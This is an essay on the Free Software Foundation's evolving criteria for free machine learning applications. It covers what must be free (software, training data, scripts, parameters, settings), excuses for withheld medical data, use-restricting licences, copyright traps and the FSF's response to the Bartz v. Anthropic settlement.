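# The Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications

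## Free software, machine learning and the history of the FSF's work

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) is developing criteria for deciding whether a machine learning application respects its users' freedom. The FSF is a nonprofit organisation that campaigns for computer users' control over their own computing. In October 2024 it announced this work and gave its position so far, which is that the software, the training data and the scripts that process the data must all be free. The criteria would extend to machine learning the definition of free software that the FSF has applied to ordinary programs since the 1980s.

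Richard Stallman founded the FSF in 1985 to support the GNU Project, his effort to build an operating system that anyone could use, share and change. The FSF maintains the definition of free software. It also wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets people change a program and pass it on if they pass on the same freedoms with it. The FSF's Licensing and Compliance Lab, which dates from 2001, handles questions about such licences. According to an appeal to donors (Free Software Foundation, 2025), the Lab also deals with GPL violations, collects the copyrights that contributors to GNU sign over, and helps run a public directory of free programs. It had answered more than 150 emailed questions about licensing in the previous year. The FSF told its supporters that the licensing team had one full-time employee and a handful of volunteers in 2022, which partly explains the pace of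 what followed.

### The four freedoms and source code

"Free" refers here to liberty. A company may charge for a free program, and a program that costs nothing may be nonfree. Under the definition, which the FSF publishes in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0);
- to study how the program works and change it (freedom 1);
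- to redistribute copies (freedom 2);
- to distribute copies of their changed versions (freedom 3).

The freedoms are numbered from 0 for historical reasons. Stallman published the first version of the definition in February 1986, and around 1990 the list had three freedoms, numbered from 1. The FSF then realized that it also had to state the freedom to run a program, and put it first as number 0 because it was more basic than the others. The wording about liberty and price has not changed during the machine learning work. *Free as in freedom or free as in beer* (Robertson, 2026) quotes it from a version of the page dated 9 June 2026.

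A program that withholds any of the four freedoms is nonfree, and the FSF recognises no category between free and nonfree. The GNU Project considers all nonfree programs equally unethical, though it grants that some fall further short of being free than others. If program A automatically launches program B, and someone plans to distribute A as it stands, both have to be free.

Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on source code. Programmers write in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates the text into instructions for the machine. A user who has only the translated version can run and copy it but has little hope of changing it. The GNU Project therefore makes access to the source code a precondition for these freedoms. Like the GPL, it defines source code as the preferred form of the program for making changes. Under this definition, the source is whatever form the developer actually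 edits, so deliberately scrambled text does not count.

### The parts of a machine learning application

Unlike an ordinary program, whose rules a person writes, a machine learning application uses rules that a training program derives from examples. Suppose a botanical society wants an application that names the plant in a photograph. Its members collect 10,000 photographs of twenty species and label each photograph with its species. Short programs called scripts then prepare this training data by cropping every picture to the same size, removing duplicates and setting aside a tenth of the photographs for testing.

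The society's developers then choose the structure of the model. It is a long calculation that takes in the colour values of a photograph and gives out twenty scores, one per species. The calculation contains perhaps a million adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. At first they have random values and the scores are worthless. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the model, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and works out for each parameter how the error would change if the parameter rose slightly (the slope of the error). It then adjusts each one:

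new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the error

If a parameter is 0.50, the slope is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.48. The program repeats this for thousands of batches. When the scores on the test photographs stop improving, the developers stop training and save the parameters in a file.

Separate software, perhaps on a phone, loads that file, takes in a new photograph and shows the species with the highest score. It doesn't need the 10,000 photographs or the scripts. Someone who receives only this software and the parameters has a working plant identifier but almost no record of how it was made.

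The FSF divides such an application into software and non-software elements. The preparation scripts, the training program and the program on the phone are software, and each has source code in the usual sense. The photographs, the labels and the parameters are non-software. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, the slides for a 2025 talk, Kooyman and Siewicz also count the settings of the training run as non-software: the structure of the model, the starting values, the learning rate, the batch size, and regularisation, meaning measures that keep a model from merely memorising its examples. They add that these elements have no equivalent of source code, a difficulty that sets machine learning apart. The parameter file resembles a compiled program in that the phone can use it and a person can't read it, but no developer wrote a readable original.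 The training program computed it from photographs, which people can look at but which contain no instructions.

The FSF had already called for works other than programs to be free. The GNU Project holds that software manuals must be free, partly because they are in effect part of the software. Unlike a trained model, though, a manual has an obvious editable form.

Developers can change a trained model in two ways. In incremental training, or fine-tuning, they start from the existing parameters and train further on new examples. If the plant classifier does badly in winter, the society can train it further on a few hundred winter photographs, and so can anyone else with the parameter file and suitable training software. This is quick and doesn't require the original photographs.

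Retraining from scratch means computing the parameters anew from the data. Suppose one member of the society confused two ferns and mislabelled 300 pictures. The developers can correct the labels, reset the parameters to new random values and repeat the whole run, so the mistake does not affect the new model. To do this, they need the photographs, the scripts, the settings and enough computing power. Retraining a plant classifier might take an evening on one machine, but retraining a large language model (LLM), which learns from an enormous body of text to produce more of it, is far beyond what most users can do. Kooyman and Siewicz want users to be able to do both kinds of training.

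### From Copilot to a working group

The FSF's first organised work on machine learning concerned Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts a great deal of free software, introduced it in the summer of 2021. The FSF called for white papers on the philosophical and legal questions Copilot raised. It published five in February 2022 and counted more than 9,000 downloads over the next couple of months. The FSF also raised an older complaint, that Copilot ran as a service on someone else's computers, so its users had no copy of the program to study or change.

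In *Unjust algorithms* (Kooyman, 2022), an article in the Spring 2022 issue of the FSF's Bulletin, executive director Zoë Kooyman described the call for papers as a first step. Her main example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office looked for fraud with a machine learning system that treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. Officials withdrew aid from families and fined them tens of thousands of euros, sometimes hundreds of thousands. By Kooyman's figures, the scandal affected 26,000 people, and 1,675 children were taken from their parents. She argued that the system might have done less harm if the public had known what software and identifiers it used.

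The example fits the four freedoms imperfectly, because they belong to a program's users, and the user in this case was the tax office. To address this, Kooyman also demanded that government software be free and open to inspection by citizens. On machine learning in general, she acknowledged, "We do not yet have an elegant definition" of what developers must share along with the program. For guidance, she pointed to the GPL's preferred form for modification and its rule on installation information, the material a user needs to install a changed version on a device.

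Two and a half years later the FSF had a working group on the question. It published a preliminary statement on 22 October 2024, the same month the Open Source Initiative released its Open Source AI Definition. The FSF's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), presented the statement as the conclusions reached "so far". The FSF had waited for a technology to spread before settling its terms once before. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* compares the debate to the earlier one over online services, which ended in the Affero GPL, a variant of the GPL that requires anyone who runs a modified program on a server for other people to offer them its source code. FOSS Force thinks the discussion of AI may again have come too late to have much influence.

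Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager, presented the work in progress at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels, on Sunday 2 February 2025. The abstract for their talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, described the FSF as preparing a statement of criteria. They opened by saying that they were not machine learning experts, did not have all the answers, and had come to collect questions. They said they had taken up the subject because people were doing more and more of their computing with machine learning and kept asking the FSF about it, and because companies were engaging in what the FSF calls freewashing, which is presenting something as free when its terms withhold freedom. According to the transcript, they set no deadline for the criteria but said "it's not going to take us years". They wanted the standard to last for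 the next forty years.

The FSF says "machine learning" because it does not believe that these systems have intelligence. The speakers said that a neural network asked for an artichoke recipe returns the most probable response without any idea of what an artichoke is. This view is contested, but the criteria do not depend on it, because they concern whether users can study, change and share a system, not whether it understands anything. The speakers also chose the term because they did not want the peculiar problems of LLMs to set the standard for every kind of machine learning, including small systems whose training data is easy to manage. The usage is fairly recent. Kooyman wrote freely of "AI" in 2022, whereas Kooyman (2026), in *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, writes of "so-called artificial intelligence" and "machine learning systems".

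Later in 2025, Siewicz discussed LLMs with the developers of GNU's programming tools at their annual meeting, the GNU Tools Cauldron. The session was on 28 September (GNU Tools Cauldron, *Krzysztof Siewicz*, 2025), and the news site LWN reported on it in *The FSF considers large language models*. The session's description, *Licensing Birds of a Feather* (Siewicz, 2025), listed the licensing problems of accepting LLM-generated code. These problems are related to the criteria for free machine learning applications, but they concern a model's output, and a GNU maintainer could need to resolve them whether or not the model itself was free.

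One account of the session, FAUN.dev's *FSF Talks GPL Compliance and AI Code at GNU Cauldron*, bears on the criteria because it mentions an ongoing effort to develop new licences for machine learning. Months earlier, when an audience member at FOSDEM asked about new licensing schemes, the answer was "not yet". If FAUN.dev is right, the FSF's position had changed since then. But the article is a brief secondhand summary that dates the session two days too early, and it does not make clear whose effort it means.

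### Where the criteria stand in December 2026

The FSF does not appear to have published final criteria. The 1 December 2026 issue of its newsletter, the *Free Software Supporter* (2026), covers phones, schools and refrigerators but not finished criteria. One issue is weak evidence, but other FSF pages are consistent with it. In May 2026, the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page described the FSF as "currently working on" the question. The Lab's appeal to donors in late 2025, a fairly detailed account of the year's work, did not mention the criteria.

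*Free Software Foundation defines criteria for freedom in machine learning*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, reports instead that the working group has finished and that a formal definition is being drafted. Google's Gemini model wrote it in June 2026, and the summary's only source is a link with the same headline as the FSF's October 2024 announcement. The FSF wrote then of a working group set up "to come to a conclusion" and of the conclusions reached so far, which the model may well have misread as meaning that the group had finished. The summary is therefore not evidence of progress since 2024.

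The FSF is already applying its position, although the wording is not final. In March 2026, in a comment on Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright suit against the developer of the Claude models, it urged Anthropic and other companies that train LLMs on huge downloads from the internet to provide the models to their users "in freedom", as Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reported. In an April post, it declared a family of licences that forbid harmful uses of AI to be nonfree. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the post's list of what users need in order to control their computing, which includes complete training inputs and source code. The Free Software Directory is more cautious and evaluates only the software in a machine learning application, though it warns readers that the data and the model may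 also affect their freedom. The plant classifier could therefore be listed there if its programs were free, even if the society released none of its photographs.

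## What the FSF says must be free, and why

The FSF's criteria, unlike the Directory's evaluations, cover the whole application, and most of the debate about them is over the training data. In its October 2024 statement, quoted by FOSS Force, the FSF wrote that it could not call a machine learning application free "unless all its training data and the related scripts for processing it" respect users according to the four freedoms. Two FSF posts from 2026 add detail, mainly about the trained model and the settings used to train it.

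### The requirements

As with other free software, users must receive the source code of every program in the application under terms that grant all four freedoms. The FSF specified in its April 2026 post, quoted by Slashdot, that this covers the programs for training and testing as well as those that run the finished tool. With only the source code of the phone program, a user could redesign the screen or add a map, but would learn nothing about how the society trained the model.

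The FSF also requires the raw training data to be free. For the plant classifier, that means the original, uncropped photographs and their labels. A user who receives only the cropped squares can't recover a leaf that a script cut off. The main reason is freedom 1, since users need the data to study and change what the model learned. The other freedoms also apply, so users must be able to use the photographs for any purpose and pass them on, changed or unchanged.

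Some details are unsettled. At FOSDEM, Siewicz and Kooyman pointed out that free licences for data already exist and that some data is in the public domain. When a listener asked how a licence that requires crediting the author would work in machine learning, they called it a challenge and left it unresolved. A participant in *Training data access*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, raised a practical difficulty. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a compiled program must be ready to supply its source code, and a link to someone else's copy may not be enough, because that copy can disappear. If the same duty applied to data, anyone who shared the classifier might have to keep 10,000 photographs available, and anyone who shared a large language model might have to store many terabytes of text. However, this duty comes from copyleft licences like the GPL, and not all free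 licences are copyleft.

The scripts are software, so the first requirement arguably covers them. The FSF names them separately, presumably because a developer could publish the data and the program but keep the scripts private. The scripts show which photographs the society discarded as duplicates and which it set aside for testing. Without them, a user would have to guess, and freedom 1 would be less useful.

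The sentence quoted from the 2024 statement does not mention the parameters. In August 2023, someone on a GNU mailing list had asked Richard Stallman whether a language model's parameters were "just data" or more like a compiled program. Stallman (2023) replied, tentatively, that the answer did not matter much. He said the models were certainly "part of the control over the system's behavior", so developers ought to release them under a free licence. The FSF's 2026 posts make the requirement explicit. In March, in the comment on Anthropic that Slashdot quotes, the FSF asked for the "complete model", and in April it listed the trained model among the things users need. Users need the parameters to run the application at all (freedom 0), to train it further (freedom 1) and to share it in working order (freedoms 2 and 3).

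Stallman added that no model he had heard of met this standard. Some had licences that restricted how people could use them. Others were secret and available only through the developer's server, an arrangement that he calls "service as a software substitute" and that the FSF had already criticised in Copilot. Connecting through a free program does not give users control of the service, because the computing happens on the server. As far as Stallman could recall, GNU had no rule against adding features to its Emacs editor, itself a free program, that connect to such servers. His survey is now out of date, as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released the parameters of large models under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use. Developers now often meet the requirement for parameters, but far fewer meet the one for data.

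The last item is the training configuration, which includes the model's structure and the learning rate. The FSF listed it in both of its 2026 posts. Suppose a user corrects the 300 mislabelled ferns and retrains the classifier with a guessed learning rate. If the new model does worse on orchids, the user can't tell whether the labels or the guess caused it. Kooyman and Siewicz also mention testing data in their slides. The user needs the society's test photographs to compare the two models fairly. Even with all of this, two training runs on the same data will normally produce different parameters, because training usually starts from random values. The FSF wrote in 2024 of retraining "differently from scratch", which suggests that it cares more about users being able to make a changed model than about exact reproduction.

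### The argument from control

Put in steps, the FSF's argument for free training data runs as follows:

1. Users should control the computing they do.
2. To control it, they must be able to study and change what determines how a program behaves.
3. In a machine learning application, the training data helps determine this.
4. Having the parameters, and being able to train them further, does not give users enough control over what the data determined.
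5. Therefore the training data must be free.

The FSF's argument starts from the moral basis of the free software movement. The GNU Project argues that when users do not control a program, the program controls the users and the developer controls the program, which makes it an "instrument of unjust power". Someone who only wants to know the name of a flower may not care about this, but that objection isn't specific to machine learning, since the same person would disagree with the FSF about a text editor too.

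The second step needs a limit, because an ordinary program also depends on design notes, bug reports and whatever its programmers read at university, and the FSF has never required developers to publish these. One way to draw the line is by how each thing affects the program. Changing a design note has no effect until a programmer reads it and writes new code, whereas changing the photographs and rerunning the training program produces a different classifier without anyone writing new code. The data is direct input to a mechanical process, which seems a good enough reason to treat it differently from the notes.

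The FSF could argue for free training data more directly by treating the data as source code, but it does not. The security expert Bruce Schneier holds that "the training data is the source code" of a neural network, because the data programs it. If so, the existing definition of free software would already require the data. Kooyman and Siewicz are more cautious and see no equivalent of source code here. The GPL's test supports their caution, since it defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, and for a trained model that form depends on the change. A developer who wants better results in winter would probably start from the parameters, while one who has found mislabelled ferns would go back to the labels.

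In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, an October 2024 forum thread, someone replying from the Open Source Initiative's side noted that both the OSI and the FSF deny that training data is source code in the usual sense. The writer inferred that the FSF was not unequivocally demanding free data. I don't think that follows.

The GNU Project asks for source code because users need it for freedoms 1 and 3, and the same reasoning applies to anything else they need for those freedoms. The FOSDEM slides, from four months later, also state without qualification that training data should be free.

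Another objection is that the data does not make a model intelligible. A participant in *Training data access* argued that a model's operations are equally well defined whether or not anyone knows what data produced them. This is true, because the parameter file and the model's structure fully specify the calculation. Looking through 10,000 photographs will not explain why one parameter is 0.48. Siewicz and Kooyman partly conceded this when they spoke of users learning what is inside an application "to the extent possible". But the data can still explain a failure. If the classifier keeps getting alpine plants wrong, a user with the photographs may find that only a dozen show alpine plants. The argument for releasing the data also rests on the ability to make changes, which does not require understanding the parameters.

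### Whether further training is enough

The weakest step in the FSF's argument is the claim that parameters and incremental training do not give users enough control. Using bias as the example, Siewicz said at FOSDEM that, as far as he knew, incremental training could not remove a bias that a model had already learned. But a few minutes later, he listed whether removing bias requires retraining from scratch as one of the FSF's open questions.

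The FSF's claim about bias is too strong as a general rule. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that image models could keep biases from their first round of training when they were trained further for a new task. But fairly small changes to the new training examples corrected these biases, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

The case is better for knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text on topics related to biological weapons. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of such text, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than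 ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

This supports the FSF's view that changing the data can achieve things that later training can't, but the case is a special one because the researchers wanted a change that would survive a determined attempt to reverse it. If a user changes a private copy of the plant classifier, nobody is trying to undo the change, so a shallower one may be good enough.

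When new data arrives, the usual approach is to discard the old image model and train a new one on everything. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) instead continued training the old model on a mixture of old and new data, and matched the accuracy of a fresh start with up to 2.7 times less computation. So retraining from scratch may be unnecessary even for a thorough update. But the method needs the old data, because a model updated with only new examples tends to lose some of what it learned before. For example, a flower classifier updated with only winter photographs may get worse at summer flowers. The botanical society can prevent this by mixing in its original photographs, which an outsider with only the parameters doesn't have.

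The FSF would do better to defend the more modest claim that users need the original data to make some important changes, and can make others more easily or reliably with it. That is still enough for its conclusion, even if incremental training sometimes works, because its standard is that users should have everything they need to control their computing.

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model, so the freedom to do so may seem of little use. The FSF again answers that LLMs should not set the standard. At FOSDEM, the speakers accepted that some existing models would fail the test, and they expected smaller systems to become more common. Free software also offers a partial answer. Most Emacs users have never compiled it, but they benefit because others can compile it, change it and share the result. Similarly, a university could retrain a model once and give everyone the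 new parameters. This works well for a plant classifier and for models of moderate size. Only a few companies and governments could retrain the very largest models, and other people would mainly gain the ability to inspect the data or reuse parts of it.

### Freedom 0 and "Responsible AI" licences

Data and scripts mainly serve the freedoms to study and change a program. The dispute over "Responsible AI" licences (RAIL) instead concerns freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. These licences forbid a list of harmful uses, such as surveillance or crime prediction, and can cover data, models, applications or source code. A variant called OpenRAIL lets people use, share and sell the work without paying, as long as they avoid the forbidden uses. The image generator Stable Diffusion was first released under an OpenRAIL licence.

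The argument for such licences is that a developer who releases a model gives up control over what happens to it. The developer may know that the model is unreliable at judging people, and legislation against using it that way may be years away. A licence can forbid that use immediately and require everyone who passes the model on to keep the restriction. The botanical society, for example, might forbid anyone to use its classifier to find protected orchids to sell. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023), a column by a member of the initiative behind the licences, presents them as a route to "decentralized control of AI".

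The FSF rejects use restrictions outright. Its summary of the April 2026 post, reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), calls any software licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". The FSF also argues in the post that use restrictions do not stop a developer from exercising power over users, and that they can keep people from using a program for the common good. It recommends public support for free tools, strong copyleft licences, and handing copyrights to organisations that have the resources to enforce copyleft as better remedies for injustice. In January 2025, according to Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, the FSF's directors similarly argued that licences which forbid harmful practices would not achieve their goal.

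These arguments are not equally strong. The FSF complains that RAIL licences do not require developers to provide training data, settings or source code. That is a fair criticism of how companies market the licences, but if a developer released the data, settings and code and forbade surveillance, the FSF would still call the result nonfree. Whether the restrictions work depends on how often people break them and what happens when they do. The argument from freedom 0 does not depend on such facts. If a developer may decide which purposes are acceptable, users do not fully control their computing, even when the developer decides well.

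Some Slashdot readers replied that the GPL is itself a list of restrictions. It is, but its conditions apply when someone distributes a program, and anyone may run the program for any purpose. Another reader worried that governments, which hold large amounts of personal data, can do far more harm with unrestricted software than ordinary people can. That is a serious worry, though a government willing to abuse such data may not feel bound by a copyright licence.

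The FSF applies the same rule to causes it supports. At FOSDEM, someone asked whether the criteria would consider environmental damage. The speakers said they kept the issue in mind but could "probably guarantee" it would not be in the definition. They said they could no longer call an application free if it had a limit on it, even one they personally thought would benefit the world.

### Four ways to release the plant classifier

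Suppose the botanical society considers four releases, each of which adds something to the one before. It puts everything it releases under free terms. The FSF has not ruled on this invented case, but its criteria give clear results:

| What the society releases | What a user can change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters only | Can train the model further, after working out its structure and finding or writing suitable software | Nonfree |
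| The parameters and the code that runs them | Can also change the phone program, and can more easily adapt the model to winter photographs | Nonfree |
| The above, plus the scripts, training program and settings | Can also train a new classifier in the same way on other photographs | Nonfree |
| The above, plus the raw photographs and labels | Can also correct the fern labels, add or remove photographs, and retrain on the result | Free |

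The programs in the second and third releases are free software, and other projects can reuse them, but each application as a whole is nonfree. Someone with the third release could collect thousands of new photographs and build a good classifier, but could not find or correct the 300 mislabelled ferns in the society's collection.

The third release gives users much more than the first, yet the FSF puts both in the same category. Siewicz and Kooyman defended this at FOSDEM. They said that calling things "almost free" and accepting them reduces the chance of full freedom, and they hoped that a strict line would push developers to look for solutions instead of asking for exceptions. The drawback is that users can't tell from the label how far an application falls short. A society that publishes its scripts but can't publish its photographs gets the same label as one that publishes neither. The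 FSF judges separately whether using a nonfree application is excusable when its developers have moral reasons to withhold the data, but the application remains nonfree.

If the society published everything in the fourth release but added its rule against orchid dealers, the classifier would be nonfree, even though users could still correct every label and retrain the model.

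## Training data that cannot be released

The botanical society could publish its photographs, but some other developers hold data that they have good reason to keep private or no right to share, such as patients' records, images of abuse and books by other people. The FSF gave a conditional answer about medical data in 2024 but has not answered most of the other questions.

### Patient records

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to find wrist fractures in X-rays, using 40,000 images of its own patients labeled with the doctors' diagnoses. The patients agreed to be treated, but they did not agree to have their images published. The hospitals can remove the names, but an image together with an age, a date and a rare injury may still identify someone.

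The FSF's 2024 statement covers this kind of case, in a passage that FOSS Force quotes in full. The FSF accepts that there may be "valid moral reasons for not releasing training data, such as personal medical data". It would still describe the application as a whole as nonfree. But using it "could be ethically excusable" if it helps someone do a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease or injury. The FSF would consider such use just only on two further conditions:

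- the software in the application must be free;
- users must receive the whole application in a form that "reasonably and flexibly supports incremental training, or retraining differently from scratch, or both".

The excuse is narrow. It doesn't cover a company that hides its X-rays from competitors, because that reason is commercial rather than moral. If the hospitals kept the parameters on a server and let doctors upload images, they would not be distributing the application. The botanical society probably couldn't use the excuse either, even if its members had taken the photographs in private gardens, because naming plants is rarely vital for society. The FSF did not say who decides what is vital.

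Nobody outside the hospitals has the 40,000 images, so users could retrain from scratch only on substitute data. The FSF's retraining condition seems to allow this, since it requires a form that supports retraining "differently" and does not require the original data. To meet the condition this way, the hospitals would have to release their scripts, training program and settings, and ideally their instructions for labelling an X-ray. A clinic abroad with 3,000 X-rays of its own could then train a new model, though it would probably be less accurate than the original. A large university hospital might match or exceed the original's accuracy.

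Because of the word "or", the hospitals could also skip all this and support only incremental training. At FOSDEM, the speakers said that incremental training is not enough for freedom. These positions are compatible because the FSF can reasonably ask less of an application it excuses than of one it calls free. But the excuse guarantees users rather little. The clinic could adapt the model to its older X-ray machine, but it couldn't find out whether the hospitals' doctors had mislabelled one type of fracture, or whether hardly any of the patients were children.

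The clinic can at least test the model on patients whose diagnoses it already knows. The GNU Project's *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)* gives recognising a medical condition in an image of tissue as an example of output that can reflect real knowledge, because scientists check it against experimental tests. It accepts "artificial intelligence" for such systems, a term the FOSDEM speakers avoided for machine learning in general. The clinic might find through testing that the model fails on children, but it would not learn why.

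Releasing the parameters may also expose patients' data, because models sometimes memorise parts of what they were trained on. An outsider may be able to extract a record or work out that a particular patient was in the data. The hospitals would then have the same moral reason to withhold the parameters as the X-rays, and they could not meet the FSF's conditions. They would need to train the model in a way that limits memorisation, which might make it less accurate.

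A FOSDEM listener suggested using the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to press for free software, arguing that its Article 22 requires automated decisions about people to be explainable. The speakers agreed that this affected their work at least indirectly. But the GDPR also restricts what hospitals can do with health records, so a hospital could cite it both as a reason to open up a model and as a reason to keep the training data closed.

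The FSF does not treat its 2024 answer as final. In February 2025, Kooyman and Siewicz listed as an open question whether using an application without available training data is morally justifiable. Siewicz said the hard case is when the model does something really useful for society and a user's own data would not be enough to train it.

### Whether the excuse concedes a grey area

Within days, the person who started the Open Source Initiative forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* objected to the excuse, after praising the FSF for consistency. This person argued that in many nonfree models, most of the work goes into collecting and curating the data, so outsiders who cannot see the data cannot collaborate on equal terms. Someone replying from the OSI's side said the FSF's position is very similar to the OSI's. This writer argued that the FSF equates "free"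 with "moral", so by accepting that a nonfree application can be ethically excusable, it admits a grey area between the two. The writer thought the reason was that data is not source code.

The best reply is to separate whether the application is nonfree from whether a doctor should use it anyway. It is nonfree because its users can't study the X-rays, correct their labels or pass the data on. A good reason for withholding the X-rays bears on whether to use the application, but the doctor still doesn't have them, so the application is still nonfree.

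The FSF's history contains a precedent. The GNU Project (2015) recalls that in the 1980s every early part of GNU had to depend on nonfree software. No C program could run without a nonfree compiler until GNU's own compiler worked. The developers did not call this software free, even though they had to use it to build a free replacement.

However, the objection is partly right. GNU's developers blamed the owners of the nonfree software they had to use, whereas the FSF accepts that the hospitals may be right to withhold their data. In this case, calling an application "nonfree" does not imply that it is unethical. The FSF can reconcile this with its view that nonfree software is always unethical, because it excuses only applications whose software is free. But this means it holds data to a different moral standard from software, which is close to what the writer on the forum said. The two organisations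 still disagree, because the OSI is willing to call a system open source when its developer cannot share the data, and the FSF would call the same system nonfree.

### Images of child abuse

A listener at FOSDEM, who described himself as a supporter of the FSF's European sister organisation, said he had trouble with the OSI's definition but also with the claim that training data should always be open. Developers need images of child sexual abuse to train a system that detects them, he argued, and offering those images to every user would be unthinkable.

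The speakers replied that they had the same dilemma on their own slide. They accepted that, at least for now, a nonfree system may be morally justifiable in some situations. But they added that "that's not the answer we're giving you" and that they were still asking themselves the question. They did not mention the 2024 conditions, although a detector could arguably meet them. Its job is specialised and plausibly vital for society, its software could be free, and its developers could distribute it in a form that supports further training.

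But hardly anyone could use that form in practice. Patients can consent to share their X-rays, and a clinic can collect its own, but each copy of an abuse image further harms the child, and possessing one is a crime in most countries. Only the police and a few authorised bodies could lawfully retrain the detector, so the condition would not help anyone else. Distributing the detector might also defeat its purpose, since an offender with a private copy could alter an image until the detector missed it. The FSF's conditions are based on the assumption that it is good for users to have the application, but some of this detector's users would be the people it is meant to catch.

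The speakers still refused to soften the division between free and nonfree, because "it's very easy to give people an out". A strict division might indeed lead some developers to a design that doesn't need the sensitive data. For example, a developer might combine a model that estimates a person's age with one that recognises nudity, training each on lawful images. This detector may well miss things that one trained on real cases would catch. If it does, the better detector will remain nonfree, and a child protection agency should presumably use it anyway. The strict division does little harm here, because calling the detector nonfree doesn't stop anyone from using it.

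### Free but trapped

Copyright prevents the release of far more training data than privacy does. The law may allow a developer to copy a book to train a model but not to share the copy. A participant in *Training data access* therefore objected to any duty to supply the data, arguing that open source developers would lose the benefit of copyright exceptions that otherwise suit them well, while a company that keeps its data secret could still use them.

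In the Free Software Foundation's talk at FOSDEM, Siewicz used an older problem to discuss such cases. In *Free But Shackled*, Stallman (2004) had warned programmers about what he called the Java trap. A program written in Java could have a free licence, but users might need Sun's nonfree Java platform to run it. The program was free, since that depends only on its licence, but it was useless in a fully free system. The problem ended when Sun released most of its platform under the GPL, which Stallman said was under way in December 2006. He warned then that any nonfree library or programming platform could cause a similar problem.

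Siewicz suggested, as a question for discussion, that a machine learning application might be "free but trapped" in the same way if legal limits kept its developer from releasing the training data. The comparison is imperfect because a trained model runs without its data, while a Java program could not run without the platform. The user needs the data only to make certain changes to the model.

The GNU Project's *When Free Software Depends on Nonfree* describes a variant that is a closer match. Some free programs work without any nonfree software until the user wants to upgrade, which requires a nonfree tool or the developer's online service to convert the old database. The GNU Project calls these programs "diachronically trapped" (trapped across time). Its example is OpenERP, a business program originally used by GNU Health, a free package for running medical clinics. Similarly, a user can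 run today's version of a model freely but may depend on the original developer for a version retrained on corrected data.

A free Java platform could replace Sun's because both followed the same specification, so existing programs could run on either. A collection of books used for training has no such specification, so someone who replaces the copyrighted books with free ones and retrains will get a different model, perhaps a worse one. Sun could also decide on its own to free most of its platform, while the copyrights in a large body of text belong to thousands or millions of people.

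The phrase is also hard to fit into the FSF's criteria. A trapped Java program counts as free, but under the 2024 statement an application whose data is not free is nonfree, whatever the reason. The simplest way to reconcile them is to call the software free but trapped and the application as a whole nonfree. But Siewicz applied the phrase to the application. If the FSF adopted that usage, it would give copyrighted data a gentler label than medical data, which would be odd, since protecting patients seems a better reason for withholding data than protecting publishers.

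When a listener feared that the FSF would end up siding with copyright trolls, the speakers answered that they did not support using copyright to block the flow of information. They did not want to abolish copyright either, and would keep using it to protect free software for as long as copyright existed. The FSF would encourage others to build models on data that anyone may distribute, but would not build them itself.

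### Bartz v. Anthropic

In March 2026, the FSF applied its demand for training data to a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors had filed against Anthropic in 2024. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a judge ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them through pirate websites. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

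Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the FSF received a notice of the settlement because it holds the copyright in *Free as in Freedom*, Sam Williams's book about Stallman. The book was among Anthropic's training data. The FSF and the publisher O'Reilly had issued it under the GNU Free Documentation License, which allows anyone to use a work for any purpose without payment but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it under the same licence.

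The FSF responded that the right thing to do was to "share complete training inputs with every user of the LLM", together with the complete model, the training settings and the software's source code. Slashdot's headline about the FSF threatening Anthropic overstated its position. The FSF wrote that it was a small organisation and had to choose which cases to pursue. *If* it took part in such a lawsuit and found that someone had violated its licence, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation".

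The FSF's legal position would not have been strong. In an online discussion under Slashdot's headline, a former member of the FSF's board argued that the licence restricts distribution, not copying. On that view, Anthropic did nothing wrong by downloading the book, or by training on it if training is fair use. Other participants disagreed because they thought a model might count as a modified version of the book. Boing Boing considers it an open question whether a court would order a company to release its models even if the FSF won.

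The larger difficulty is that Anthropic's training inputs include hundreds of thousands of books by other people. The FSF can permit Anthropic to pass on *Free as in Freedom*, but not a thriller by Bartz. If Anthropic gave every user its complete inputs, it would be distributing those books without a licence, which would probably be a more serious infringement than the one it paid to settle. When the FSF enforces the GPL, by contrast, it usually asks a company for source code that the company can release.

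Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that plaintiffs in similar cases will follow the settlement's model and demand that developers identify, separate and destroy infringing data, perhaps including datasets derived from it. A developer that has destroyed the data can't share it with users, even if the law later allows it.

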